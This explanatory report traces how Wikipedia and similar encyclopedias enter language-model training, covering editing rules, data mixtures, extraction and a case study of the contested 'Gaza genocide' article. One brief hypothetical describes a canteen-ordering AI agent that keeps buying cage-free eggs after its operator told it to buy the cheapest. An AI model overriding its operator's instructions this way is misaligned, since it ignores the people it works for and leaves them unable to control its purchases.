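# How contested crowd-edited encyclopedias shape the values language models absorb

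## What are crowd-edited encyclopedias, and what can a model absorb from them?

A crowd-edited encyclopedia is a reference work whose articles are written and edited by many contributors, mostly unpaid and mostly under pseudonyms. Wikipedia, which began in 2001, is by far the best known. Every month, hundreds of thousands of volunteers work on its more than 300 language editions and readers open its articles over 15 billion times, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025). Each edition is a separate encyclopedia with its own editors and administrators. Four of the paper's five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, so the paper is more reliable on Wikipedia's rules than on how those rules fail.

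Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck note in *Small edits, large models* (2026) that nearly every major collection includes Wikipedia, usually with extra weight. The models therefore learn from Wikipedia's pages whether or not its editors have settled their disputes over them.

### How an article gets written

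Suppose a supermarket chain has a short Wikipedia article, and an editor adds the sentence, "In 2016 the chain pledged to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, but campaigners have criticised its slow progress." On most pages the change goes live at once, and the software keeps the old version and records the time and the editor's username. A second editor thinks the sentence gives a small grievance too much room and reverts it, which means making a new edit that undoes the first. If the two keep undoing each other's edits, they have an edit war. Every article has a talk page for discussing its content, and the better course is to argue it out there until they reach something like a consensus. They might keep the pledge, move it further down, and attribute the criticism to a named group.

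Britta Gustafson, who started editing in Wikipedia's first months, described in Techdirt in July 2026 how to handle a disagreement over an article: cite the best sources, point to the relevant rule, stay calm, and take an unresolved dispute up one forum at a time. There is no editor-in-chief. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers appointed by their fellow editors, can delete pages, lock them against editing and block people, but those powers are meant for dealing with conduct, not for settling what an article should say. In a small edition with a handful of administrators, though, the power to block people is also a power over who remains to argue. The Foundation steps in only rarely, for legal or safety reasons.

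Editors in these arguments rely mostly on two rules. Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts the burden of proof on whoever adds or restores material, who must cite a reliable published source that directly supports it. Anyone may remove a challenged sentence that lacks such a citation, or mark it "citation needed" and wait. A subject that no reliable, independent source has covered should have no article. Editors can also agree to leave out a verifiable fact because it doesn't improve the article, and those who want to include it have to persuade the others.

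The other rule is neutral point of view, under which articles represent the significant published views "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Johnson and colleagues split it into tone and due weight. For tone, editors should not state an opinion as fact ("the greatest singer of the century") or a fact as opinion ("scientists believe that the Earth is round"). Under due weight, each view gets space according to its standing in reliable sources, not its popularity with editors or the public. The article on the Earth therefore has no paragraph arguing that the planet is flat, although the flat-Earth belief can have its own article.

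People outside Wikipedia often misread this rule, and the misreading matters for models. It asks for an impartial summary of the sources, which need not be impartial themselves. If the reliable coverage of a company is mostly damning, an article that follows the rule to the letter will be mostly damning too, and a model trained on it will meet damning text. (Whether neutrality ought to mean this is a long argument of its own.)

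How well the rules work depends a good deal on how many people are watching a page. Earlier research that Johnson and colleagues review found that articles become more moderate in tone as they receive more edits, because slanted pages attract editors with opposing views, while the most biased contributors leave and others become more moderate. Gustafson, who thinks the system mostly works, adds that second-tier articles don't reliably get that attention, and lists recent repairs to pages on AI regulation, Balkan politicians and wealthy businessmen outside the United States. The language editions vary even more. Each community interprets and enforces the rules for itself, chooses its own subjects, and works from whatever sources exist in its language. Johnson and colleagues found a neutral-point-of-view page in only 126 editions, but they counted pages whose titles correspond to the English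 one, so some of the other editions may follow the norm without having written it down.

Four other works matter besides Wikipedia, and all of them depart from its model on purpose:

- Baidu Baike, which the Chinese search company Baidu opened in 2006, accepts edits only from registered users, reviews them before publication and censors its articles as Chinese law demands.
- Conservapedia, which the American lawyer Andrew Schlafly founded in 2006, covers its subjects from an openly conservative and fundamentalist Christian point of view.
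- Ruwiki started in 2023 as a copy of the Russian Wikipedia, cut and rewritten to suit the Russian government's line, and ended free editing in March 2026.
- Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is not crowd-edited: a language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides on changes, as *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) describes, although *What did Elon change?* (2025) traced 56% of the articles it collected back to English Wikipedia.

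### How a model learns from a sentence

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this prediction many times and corrects the weights each time.

Suppose the supermarket article is in the training text, and the model has reached "In 2016 the chain pledged to sell only cage-free". It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Say "eggs" gets 0.1. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really follows, here −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The training program then nudges all the weights in the direction that would have made "eggs" likelier. Had the model given "eggs" a probability of 0.8, the loss would have been only about 0.22 and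 the nudge would generally have been smaller. Over a whole text the quantity to reduce is

$$L=-\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and the bar means "given everything before it".

This formula treats facts and slants the same way. After "by 2025, but", training corrects the model towards "campaigners" just as it did towards "eggs". If the second editor had won the argument and the sentence had stayed out, neither correction would have happened. One sentence changes the weights very little, so a model retains patterns that recur across many pages, or material from pages that it sees many times.

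The model that comes out of this stage is a base model, which continues text. Given a question about a supermarket's eggs, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, as if completing a quiz. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference tuning), and then let it produce its own answers and reward the good ones (reinforcement learning). The order can vary. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with their post-trained versions, includes OLMo 2 7B, which went through the stages in that order, and Apertus 1.5 8B, which had reinforcement learning before preference tuning and a further alignment stage at the end.

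Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1. That ratio doesn't measure how much each phase influences the model, because post-training comes last and developers aim it directly at how the model replies. Post-training also takes more effort than its token count would lead one to expect. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter version, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days for producing the base model and about 9 for post-training, during which the developers ran each stage several times with different settings.

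### What counts as a value

"Values" is a vague term when applied to software. The useful sense is the one researchers can measure. It covers four things, and the supermarket can illustrate all of them.

Stance is the position for or against something that a text or a model expresses, for instance whether it favours a ban on battery cages. Researchers can score documents and model answers on the same scale and compare them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) did this for political questions and found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training sets and those of the models (1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly). This correlation is high, but it covers whole training sets, of which encyclopedia pages are only a part, and it does not show which texts were responsible for it. For one collection, the Pile, the estimate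 was 0.66 with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, which is compatible with no relation, and many of the model's answers were unusable.

Valence is how favourable or unfavourable the language is. Software can score it, but Johnson and colleagues warn against trusting the scores too far, because the software usually can't distinguish a neutral report of somebody's death from a hostile description of something harmless, and scores both as negative. A fair comparison holds the subject constant, for example by checking an article's wording against that of the sources it cites.

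Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to present, and in what terms. The egg pledge could be presented as a matter of animal suffering, of food prices, or of a company keeping its word, with every fact correct in all three versions. The choice of terms seems to affect models. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that training text containing moral judgements shifted a model's reasoning about animal welfare more than concrete, sensory descriptions of the same scenarios did. Under Wikipedia's rule on tone, editors should avoid such judgements in the encyclopedia's own voice. If the finding carries over to encyclopedia text, a page that follows the rule would influence a model mainly through which facts it includes and how much space it gives them.

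Finally, a model may absorb which subjects to bring up unprompted, such as whether to mention hens when asked only to describe a fast-food chain. This is the model's counterpart of due weight. Brazilek and colleagues expect models to learn to associate a chain with animal-welfare controversies if its article has a section on them, and to make that association more weakly or not at all if it doesn't.

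Factual errors are different from framing. A model that gives the pledge's deadline as 2020 instead of 2025 makes a mistake that favours nobody. The distinction is less clear for omissions, since a model can mislead by reciting only true statements. Such cases belong with framing.

A model's settled goals are also distinct from how it talks. An AI agent that orders supplies for a canteen would be pursuing a goal across situations and against instructions if it kept switching to cage-free eggs after its operator had told it to buy the cheapest. Another model could mention hens often and still order whatever it was told to, so how models talk is weak evidence of what they would try to bring about.

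### From the page to the answer

For a slant in an encyclopedia to reach somebody who is talking to a chatbot by way of training, five things have to hold.

1. The page is slanted or incomplete. The fault can lie outside any single article. Johnson and colleagues point out that each page on a controversy may be well balanced while the topic as a whole is not, if editors have written articles about the notable misdeeds of only one side.
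2. The text enters training. Developers usually work from a snapshot, a copy of all articles as they stood at one time, so a sentence that somebody reverted the day before isn't in it.
3. The model learns the slant. It may not, if the rest of the training text pulls the other way.
4. The slant survives post-training.
5. It shows in answers.

*Represented but misread* argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. If so, a model could keep a leaning internally that its answers no longer express.

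Evidence that a model learns from edited pages is often taken as evidence that its answers change too. Brazilek and colleagues write that a small editing campaign "measurably shapes how language models handle the topics those edits address", but they measured how well models predict text and acknowledge that they did not measure "what a chatbot actually says in conversation". Their results bear on whether a model learns from the pages but leave open whether a user would notice.

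Tracing a chatbot's answer back to Wikipedia is no easier. Wikipedia summarises newspapers, books and journals, and models train directly on many of the same sources, so a chatbot that sounds like a Wikipedia article may have picked up the view from the newspapers the editors used. It may also have just retrieved the article through a web search, rather than absorbed it in training. A clean test would pretrain two models on text that is identical except for the encyclopedia pages, give both the same post-training, and compare their answers. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-parameter model, from the start of training to a finished assistant, at about $2.75 million, and this test needs two such runs. Smaller models are cheaper, but most researchers have settled for substitutes: training an existing model a little further on a few hundred passages, estimating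 statistically which documents influenced a prediction, or correlating the content of the training data with the model's outputs.

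## How does encyclopedia text reach a model, and how much does it count?

Encyclopedia text can reach a model as a file of articles that the developer adds to the training mixture. It can also arrive as copied pages in a web crawl, quiz questions, rewritten articles or search results. Developers who publish their mixtures usually label only the file of articles as Wikipedia, so the published figures are a useful starting point but leave a lot out.

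### The snapshot and its share

Wikimedia regularly publishes a snapshot of each language edition of Wikipedia. Developers download one, strip out the markup, drop near-empty pages and add the remaining plain text to their training data. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's set contains the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia and of the textbook project Wikibooks, without pages of 25 words or fewer. The set dates from March 2023 and the model came out in late 2025, so nothing that editors settled in the two and a half years between could reach the model by this route.

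How much such a set counts depends on its size, on how often training runs through it, and on how much other text there is. The exposure share puts these together:

$$s=\frac{n\times k}{T}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the source, *k* the number of passes over it (epochs), and *T* the total number of training tokens, repeats included. Suppose Wikipedia comes to 5 billion tokens and a model trains on it three times in a run of 15 trillion tokens. Then *s* is 15 billion divided by 15 trillion, or 0.1%. These numbers are round but realistic. Recent counts for English Wikipedia run from under 4 billion tokens to about 10 billion, depending on how much of each page the developer keeps and how the tokenizer splits words.

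Wikipedia's share of training text used to be far larger. Google's BERT (Devlin and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018) learned from 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books, and went through all of it about 40 times. OpenAI's GPT-3 (Brown and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) drew 3% of its training text from Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up about 1.5% of *The Pile* (Gao and colleagues, 2020), an open collection that many later models used. Meta's LLaMA (Touvron and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023) drew 4.5% of its training text from Wikipedia, across 20 languages.

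| Model or collection | Wikipedia's share | Passes over Wikipedia | Passes over web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | about 76% | about 40 | no web crawl |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3% | 3.4 | 0.44 |
| The Pile (2020) | 1.5% | 3 | 1 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 4.5% | 2.45 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 (2025), main stage | 0.04% | 0.7 | 0.55 on average, up to 7 for the best pages |
| Soofi S (2026), English, main stage | 0.2% | 5 planned | 0 to 3 planned, by quality |
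| OPEN-1B (2026) | no separate source | – | 0.89 |

Wikipedia's share fell mainly because training runs have grown nearly a hundredfold since GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, while Wikipedia has grown slowly. To keep a 10-billion-token Wikipedia at 3% of a 25-trillion-token run, a developer would have to repeat it 75 times. Hardly any developer would do this, because the benefit of repeating a document drops quickly after a handful of repetitions, as Ettinger and colleagues note from earlier work.

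Soofi S, in the table, is a German and English model that a publicly funded German consortium trained in Munich. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, document its data source by source, which makes it one of the few recent models for which anyone can work out the exposure share of the whole run. The plan was five passes over English Wikipedia in the main stage and two more in a shorter final stage of high-quality text. The run used only about 87% of the main pool and slightly more than the whole of the final one. That makes about 64 billion tokens out of 26.7 trillion, or 0.24%. (The counts come from public dataset descriptions and are approximate.)

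Wikipedia makes up a larger share of the training data for Nemotron 3 Nano, a model from the chip company NVIDIA. Droste and colleagues list that share as 0.6% in the first phase of training and 1.3% in the second. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the second phase began 94% of the way through a run of 25 trillion tokens, so the Wikipedia category accounts for about 160 billion tokens, or 0.64% of the whole run. English Wikipedia is far shorter than that, so the category must contain many repeats, or other text besides the original English articles.

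Wikipedia can make up a much larger share of a small research model's training data. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), the models had between 0.6 and 2.5 billion parameters, and their training mixture of only 60 billion tokens was 6.0% Wikipedia, even though none of them went through it more than once. That share is about 140 times Wikipedia's share in Olmo 3's main stage, so anyone who finds an effect of Wikipedia text in such a model should allow for the difference before expecting the same effect in a commercial one.

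### Does Wikipedia always get extra weight?

Brazilek and colleagues state without qualification in their abstract that Wikipedia gets more weight in training than web text, but later they say this only of most of the collections they list. People often repeat the claim as if it were true of every known mixture.

Wikipedia has extra weight in a training run that goes through it more often than through web pages. The ratio of Wikipedia passes to web passes is nearly eight to one for GPT-3, three to one for The Pile, and a little over two to one for LLaMA. Wikipedia also has extra weight in the English part of Soofi S, where the main stage was planned to include five passes through Wikipedia and only three through even the best web pages.

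Soofi S's developers planned fewer passes over German Wikipedia (two) than over the best tenth of one German web crawl (8.4), because they wanted more good German web text than was available.

Olmo 3 is a borderline case. Its training covered about two thirds of the available Wikipedia text and a little over half of the available web text, which gave Wikipedia slightly more weight than the average web page. But the developers repeated the best web pages up to seven times, giving them far more weight than Wikipedia. They chose these proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures, estimating how each benchmark score depended on the mixture, and searching for the mixture with the best predicted average. The benchmarks cover question answering, mathematics and code, so the proportions don't reflect a judgment about a source's viewpoint or how far to trust an encyclopedia.

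*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained without a separate Wikipedia source. Its training mixture of about 450 billion tokens combines four public sets of web pages, code and mathematical text, and no document appears twice in training. The model could have learned from Wikipedia's articles only through copies or excerpts in those sets.

So developers commonly give Wikipedia extra weight, though there are clear exceptions. The practice was stronger in the training mixtures of 2020 to 2023 than in some recent ones.

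Nobody outside the companies can run the test on closed models. OpenAI published GPT-3's training mixture in 2020 but declined to describe GPT-4's in 2023, and the companies behind today's leading closed models don't publish what share of their training data comes from each source. Brazilek and colleagues argue that those models also trained on Wikipedia. That is very likely, but outsiders still don't know how much of it the companies used, or how often.

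A developer could meet ordinary transparency standards without mentioning a source that makes up 0.2% of its pretraining data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, credits a developer for language composition if it lists every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, and for domain composition if it reports the main domains.

### Copies and translations in the web crawl

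Web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, make up 76% of Olmo 3's main training mixture. Wikipedia's licence lets other sites reuse its articles, and many do, so a crawl can pick up the same article repeatedly.

Developers remove most of the repetition. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first deleted exact copies, which cut the pool from 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion. Where pages were nearly identical, such as one carried by several sites with different headers and footers, they kept only the most recently crawled version. Finally, they removed surplus copies of repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. Together, these steps should reduce a hundred mirrors of one article to roughly one.

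That one copy still matters because Ettinger and colleagues describe this cleaning as a step within the web pool, so the copy can sit in the mixture beside the same article from the snapshot. It may also be newer, since the crawls run to the end of 2024. If the quality filter ranks it among the best pages on its topic, training may repeat it up to seven times, but makes less than one pass through the snapshot. An article could then have more influence as an unlabeled web page than as part of "Wikipedia", and the published 0.04% would not include the web copy.

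These checks compare wording, so they miss translations. NVIDIA took web pages in nine languages, had a model translate them into English, kept those that scored well for quality, and had the best of them rephrased with four different prompts. If a French Wikipedia article was among them, it could have entered the English training text several times, each time with the French editors' choice of what to include. Text is also translated out of English. The final training stage of Soofi S used 571 billion tokens of an English web collection translated into German, almost twice as many as came from its German web crawl. A model can therefore learn to write about an issue in German partly from an American page's framing of it.

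### Filters that took Wikipedia as their model

Wikipedia can also influence which other pages get into the mixture. A quality filter is usually a small classifier. Developers give it examples of good and bad text, and it learns which words and phrases distinguish them. It then scores every page in the crawl, and developers discard pages that score below a cut-off.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples of good text included Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. For LLaMA, Meta trained a filter to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random pages, then discarded those that didn't resemble the cited ones. In effect, Wikipedia editors' judgements about which sources are reliable helped determine what the model learned from the rest of the web. If editors rarely cite a kind of publication, such as small regional newspapers, similar pages were less likely to pass the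 filter. Wikipedia's exposure share doesn't include this influence, because it counts only Wikipedia's own pages.

The open models of 2025 and 2026 use other examples of good text. For Olmo 3, these were mostly instructions and chatbot conversations, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. One of OPEN-1B's web sets comes with scores for educational value, and the developers kept only the top quarter or so. Such filters favour pages that read like a helpful answer or a lesson. An encyclopedia article may well pass, but the filters weren't designed around encyclopedias, and Wikipedia's footnotes appear to influence the choice of web pages much less than they did in 2023.

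### Questions and rewritten articles

Developers increasingly use a model to turn encyclopedia articles into other kinds of training text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had a model write reading-comprehension questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages. These make up 3.0% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage, about 70 times Wikipedia's share in the main stage. A short trial run on a mix of this material and web text scored nearly 2 points higher on question-answering tests than a run on web text alone.

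NVIDIA did something similar with FineWiki, a cleaned Wikipedia dataset built from the snapshot service of Wikimedia's data-supply business. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the developers extracted informative factual statements from the articles, had a model write a question about each, and added the questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a test run. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 40.24% to 50.16%, a large gain for so late an addition. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, because NVIDIA had converted the test to multiple choice and many of the new training questions were also multiple choice. The test also measures recall of facts, not slant. A question about when a supermarket made its cage-free pledge leaves out most of the article's framing, though it still reflects the editors' decision to include the pledge.

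For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA had a model from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models, revise English Wikipedia articles for clarity and formatting. NVIDIA also removed the references, notes and external links. The final wording was therefore a language model's, whatever balance the editors had reached, and a reader of the training text could no longer see which claims had sources. NVIDIA had reason to be wary of such models, because while preparing its post-training data it found that some of the models it used to write examples occasionally took the side of particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It filtered out those examples by searching for phrases such as "our nation", but it doesn't describe using that filter on the rewritten articles.

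The most extreme case of multiplication is SYNTH, a public dataset that the French company Pleias and the AI Alliance made by having models elaborate on 58,698 articles from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. It contains more than 41 billion words, or about 700,000 for each original article. Droste and colleagues planned to use 120 billion tokens of its English part in the main stage of Soofi S, compared with 50 billion from English Wikipedia itself. The plan gave whoever chose the articles more influence over the model's encyclopedia text than most editors have, because a selection equal to less than 1% of English Wikipedia's article count received more than twice the exposure of the complete encyclopedia.

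One company's rewrite can also spread to other companies' models. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of that model's 12.5 trillion training tokens come from data that NVIDIA released, including the collection with the rewritten Wikipedia articles. Soofi S used the same collection, which also contains a lot of synthetic mathematics and science, for 5.9% of its main training stage.

### Pages fetched while the model answers

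A chatbot with web search can use an article it never learned in training. The software sends a query to a search engine, fetches some of the pages, and places their text in the prompt beside the user's question. The model then writes an answer based on the whole prompt, and its weights don't change.

When a model uses web search, it draws on the live page. A sentence added in the morning can appear in an answer that afternoon and disappear after a revert, unless the search engine has kept an older copy. But a sentence in a training snapshot stays in the training set even if editors later remove it. An article that takes up 1,500 tokens of a 3,000-token prompt is half of the text the model is given for that answer, even if Wikipedia was only 0.1% of its training data. Researchers who want to measure what a model learned from training have to switch search off.

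### Why a small share can matter more, or less, than it looks

The exposure share counts every token equally, but a token's effect on the model can depend on when it appears in training. Developers tend to save their best text for the end, when they are lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) names Wikipedia as its example of the high-quality sources that dominate the second phase of training. That phase takes up the last quarter of the run in Nemotron 3 Ultra, compared with the last 6% in Nemotron 3 Nano. Droste and colleagues expect a model to consolidate good text most effectively during this late stage, and Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. If that is right, a Wikipedia sentence has more effect in the final stage than it would near the start.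 It is hard to say how much more, since neither group compared a model that saw a Wikipedia text early with one that saw the same text late.

Competition matters even more, at least for obscure subjects. Suppose a village politician has a Wikipedia article of 2,000 tokens, training passes over it three times, and the rest of the mixture contains 4,000 tokens about the same person. The article then supplies 6,000 of the 10,000 tokens on that politician, or 60%, although Wikipedia as a whole is 0.1% of the run. For a famous president the article might be ten times as long and still drown in hundreds of millions of tokens of news and comment. A slanted article about the villager has a good chance of becoming what the model has learned about them. The same slant in the president's article would hardly register. (A single advocacy campaign of a hundred-odd edits is tiny as a share of all training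 text, but that figure says little about its share of the text on its own subject.)

The share can also overstate Wikipedia's influence, because the crawl contains many of the sources that Wikipedia's articles summarise. A model that never trained on Wikipedia would still learn when the Second World War ended. For subjects with plenty of other coverage, adding the articles may make almost no difference. Repetition inflates the share too, because the formula counts every pass over the text equally, even though a model learns less from the fifth pass than from the first.

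## What remains of an editorial dispute once an article becomes training text?

Most sentences in Wikipedia are never disputed. Disputes over the others can take months to settle and leave long archives of argument, but hardly any of that argument reaches a language model. The model is trained on whichever wording was on the page when Wikimedia took the snapshot.

### How editors fight a dispute and end it

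A dispute usually starts with reverts. English Wikipedia limits these, and an editor who makes more than three on one page within 24 hours is likely to be blocked. The limit pushes editors to argue on the talk page instead. If they can't agree there, anyone can open a request for comment, which puts one question to editors from across the site, such as "Should the opening paragraph mention criticism of the supermarket's cage-free pledge?" Participants state a position and give a reason, typically over about a month. Then, as Jewish Journal explains in its coverage of one such discussion, an experienced, uninvolved editor often decides the outcome based on how many people support each side and how well each side's arguments fit Wikipedia's policies, so in principle a minority can win.

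In 2024, Wikipedia editors debated whether an article should mention a genocide in Gaza as fact, in Wikipedia's own voice. Opponents argued that the claim was too widely disputed and that the International Court of Justice had not yet ruled on it. Stuart Marshall, the British editor who closed the discussion, found a consensus for inclusion based on the strength of the arguments and discarded the objection that scholars had not reached a conclusion. Readers can look up his reasoning to see why the article is worded as it is.

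When editors keep reverting anyway, an administrator can protect the page. Partial protection blocks edits from new accounts, and full protection blocks edits from everyone except administrators. Administrators can also ban people for coordinated editing. Protection freezes whichever version is live at that moment, regardless of which side is right. Editors can reopen a closed dispute when new sources appear.

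### Measuring how hard people fight

Counting reverts is a poor way to find contested articles, because many reverts just remove vandalism. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues, in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), counted only mutual reverts, where each of two editors has reverted the other. Their measure of conflict is

$$M = E\sum_{\text{pairs}} \min(N_i, N_j)$$

where *E* is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts on the article, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of edits that the two members of a pair have made to it, and the sum leaves out the pair with the largest value.

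Suppose four people are fighting over the supermarket article. Ana has made 100 edits to it, Ben 40, Carl 15 and Dora 3. Ana and Ben have reverted each other, as have Ana and Carl, and Ben and Dora. Each pair counts for the smaller of its two edit totals, which gives 40, 15 and 3. Leaving out the 40, *M* is 4 × (15 + 3) = 72. If only Ana and Ben had been fighting, *M* would be 0, so two stubborn people can't make an article look controversial by themselves. Vandals add very little, since they rarely have more than an edit or two on the page.

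By this measure, Yasseri and colleagues classed fewer than 1% of English articles as seriously controversial, and they found that a few editors did most of the fighting. Some disputes ended in consensus, some went through a series of truces, and others never stopped.

A much smaller recent comparison, *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi, 2026), followed 40 English articles on stable subjects and 40 on politically or culturally controversial ones from January 2021 to March 2025. The controversial articles had significantly more reverts and more conflict. This is roughly what one would expect given how they were selected, so it mostly confirms that reverts still track controversy. On the talk pages, arguments about the controversial articles were more often about which sources to use, and more often involved accusations of ideological bias and small groups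 of editors who dominated the discussion. The last point agrees with the 2012 result.

Twenty Arabic articles that Baker and colleagues added for comparison had fewer edits, fewer reverts and less debate. The editors may have agreed, or hardly anyone may have been watching. Reverts don't show which, and a one-sided page can be free of disputes if everyone who edits it shares a view.

### What the extraction removes

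Wikimedia publishes its snapshots in several forms. The largest includes talk pages and every past version of every article. Training usually uses a much smaller one that has only the current text of the articles. A program then strips out the markup, which generally removes footnotes, "citation needed" tags and warning banners too, because Wikipedia's software stores them as markup.

Suppose the second editor has tagged the sentence about the supermarket's slow progress as needing a citation, and has put a banner above the section warning that its neutrality is disputed. A human reader sees both. Extraction removes them, so the training text presents the sentence in the same way as the one that gives the year the company opened its first shop.

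| On Wikipedia | In ordinary extracted text |
|---|---|
| Current wording, with any attribution inside the sentence | kept |
| Article title | usually kept |
| Footnotes and list of sources | usually removed |
| "Citation needed" tags and neutrality banners | usually removed |
| Padlock icon on a protected page | removed |
| Talk page, with requests for comment and the reasons for closing them | not in the file |
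| Earlier versions, including the wording that lost | not in the file |

Some traces of a dispute can survive. "Citation needed" appears as ordinary text on a web page, so copies of an article in a web crawl may still include it, and a developer could also choose to keep such tags as data. A crawler may also collect some talk pages, since they are public, but they arrive as separate documents, with nothing to connect an argument to the sentence it was about.

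Pretraining doesn't restore the editorial history that text extraction removed, because the loss doesn't depend on how often editors reverted a sentence or how narrowly it survived. The loss is calculated the same way for a sentence that nobody has questioned in ten years and one that won an edit war last night.

A model can still learn that a subject is controversial. If newspapers contradict the encyclopedia, the model trains on both, and its predictions will reflect the disagreement to some extent. A well-written article also describes the public controversy over its subject, and that description remains in the training text. The editors' argument over wording is lost. After extraction, the main remaining sign of doubt is a sentence's own phrasing, such as "according to campaigners". Attribution therefore matters more in training text than on the website, where a doubtful reader can check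 the footnote or open the talk page.

### The opening sentence of "Gaza genocide"

Wikipedia editors have had this kind of argument over an English-language article on Israel's conduct in Gaza. According to a draft for The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, an editor created the article in December 2023 as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza", and within a week an administrator had restricted it to experienced accounts. In 2024, after months of debate, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide". The Israeli news site Ynet reported in *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide* that supporters of the new title pointed to a broad academic consensus and cited Holocaust historians, genocide scholars and legal experts. Ynet also accused the discussion of bias against Israel. The Signpost draft lists two quick attempts at deletion and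 four other proposals to change the title, all of which failed.

By the autumn of 2025, the Wikipedia article's first sentence defined the Gaza genocide as "the ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* reproduced the whole opening paragraph, which listed acts and then named those who had "recognised" the genocide, including a United Nations commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide Scholars and several human rights groups. Readers could see who held the view, but the word "recognised" treated the claim as true instead of attributing it to them.

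An administrator locked the page on 28 October 2025, after further disputes. On 2 November Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, wrote on its talk page that the article stated a "highly contested" claim in Wikipedia's voice and needed immediate correction. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that CNN's Walter Isaacson had already asked Wales about the article in an interview broadcast the day after his post, and that Wales had called it one of the worst entries he'd seen in a long time. Wales has no special editorial privileges and rarely joins such discussions. He suggested an opening saying that "multiple governments, NGOs, and legal bodies" had "described or rejected" the characterisation of Israel's actions as genocide.

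Editors objected on several grounds, which Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) and the Signpost draft record:

- An editor with the username Hemiauchenia asked why the views of the "largely impartial" UN and human rights scholars should count no more than those of partisan commentators and governments.
- Cortador replied that Wikipedia has never treated all voices as equal, and that if it did, its article on the Earth would have to present the planet's shape as an open question.
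- Darouet thought Wales was asking editors to betray scholarship under political pressure.
- Bluethricecreamman pointed to dozens of hours of discussion and several requests for comment behind the existing text.

Wilmot reports that this last grievance explains part of the anger. One editor told Wales to show his homework.

Both sides were appealing to the same policy. Wales told Hemiauchenia that governments, analysts and NGOs were still debating the question, and that editors should document the debate without taking sides. As Johnson and colleagues describe it, the policy partly supports him, because editors are supposed to describe controversies on contentious subjects, not resolve them. But it also rejects an artificial middle ground and requires due weight, which favours his critics. The main question is whether "Israel is committing genocide" had become a finding, which editors may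 state plainly, or was still an opinion, which they have to attribute.

Cortador's comparison with the flat Earth overstates the case. South Africa's genocide suit against Israel was still before the International Court of Justice, and some serious critics of the war rejected the term. Gizmodo cites Ehud Olmert, a former Israeli prime minister who pointed to evidence of war crimes but stopped short of calling them genocide. But Wales's phrase "described or rejected" doesn't tell readers how many bodies took each position or what expertise they had, which due weight is meant to convey. An opening could have attributed the claim and kept the proportions by naming the UN commission and the scholars' association first, then the governments and experts who disagreed.

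NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025) reported that more than 40 advocacy organisations had urged editors and the Wikimedia Foundation's trustees to resist Wales and his co-founder Larry Sanger, whom they accused of attempting censorship. Their letter, which the Council on American-Islamic Relations posted (CAIR, 2025), quotes the genocide scholar Omer Bartov and Amnesty International. Under Wikipedia's due-weight policy, editors should give some weight to those sources but none to the number of signatures.

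Wales did not get the wording he wanted, and in November 2026 the first sentence was word for word the same as a year earlier. Elsewhere in the paragraph, the list of acts now included the targeted killing of children, and governments had joined the list of those who recognise the genocide, "in either a legal or scholarly sense". Several paragraphs down, the introduction also said that Israel denies the charge and that some academics and countries dispute it.

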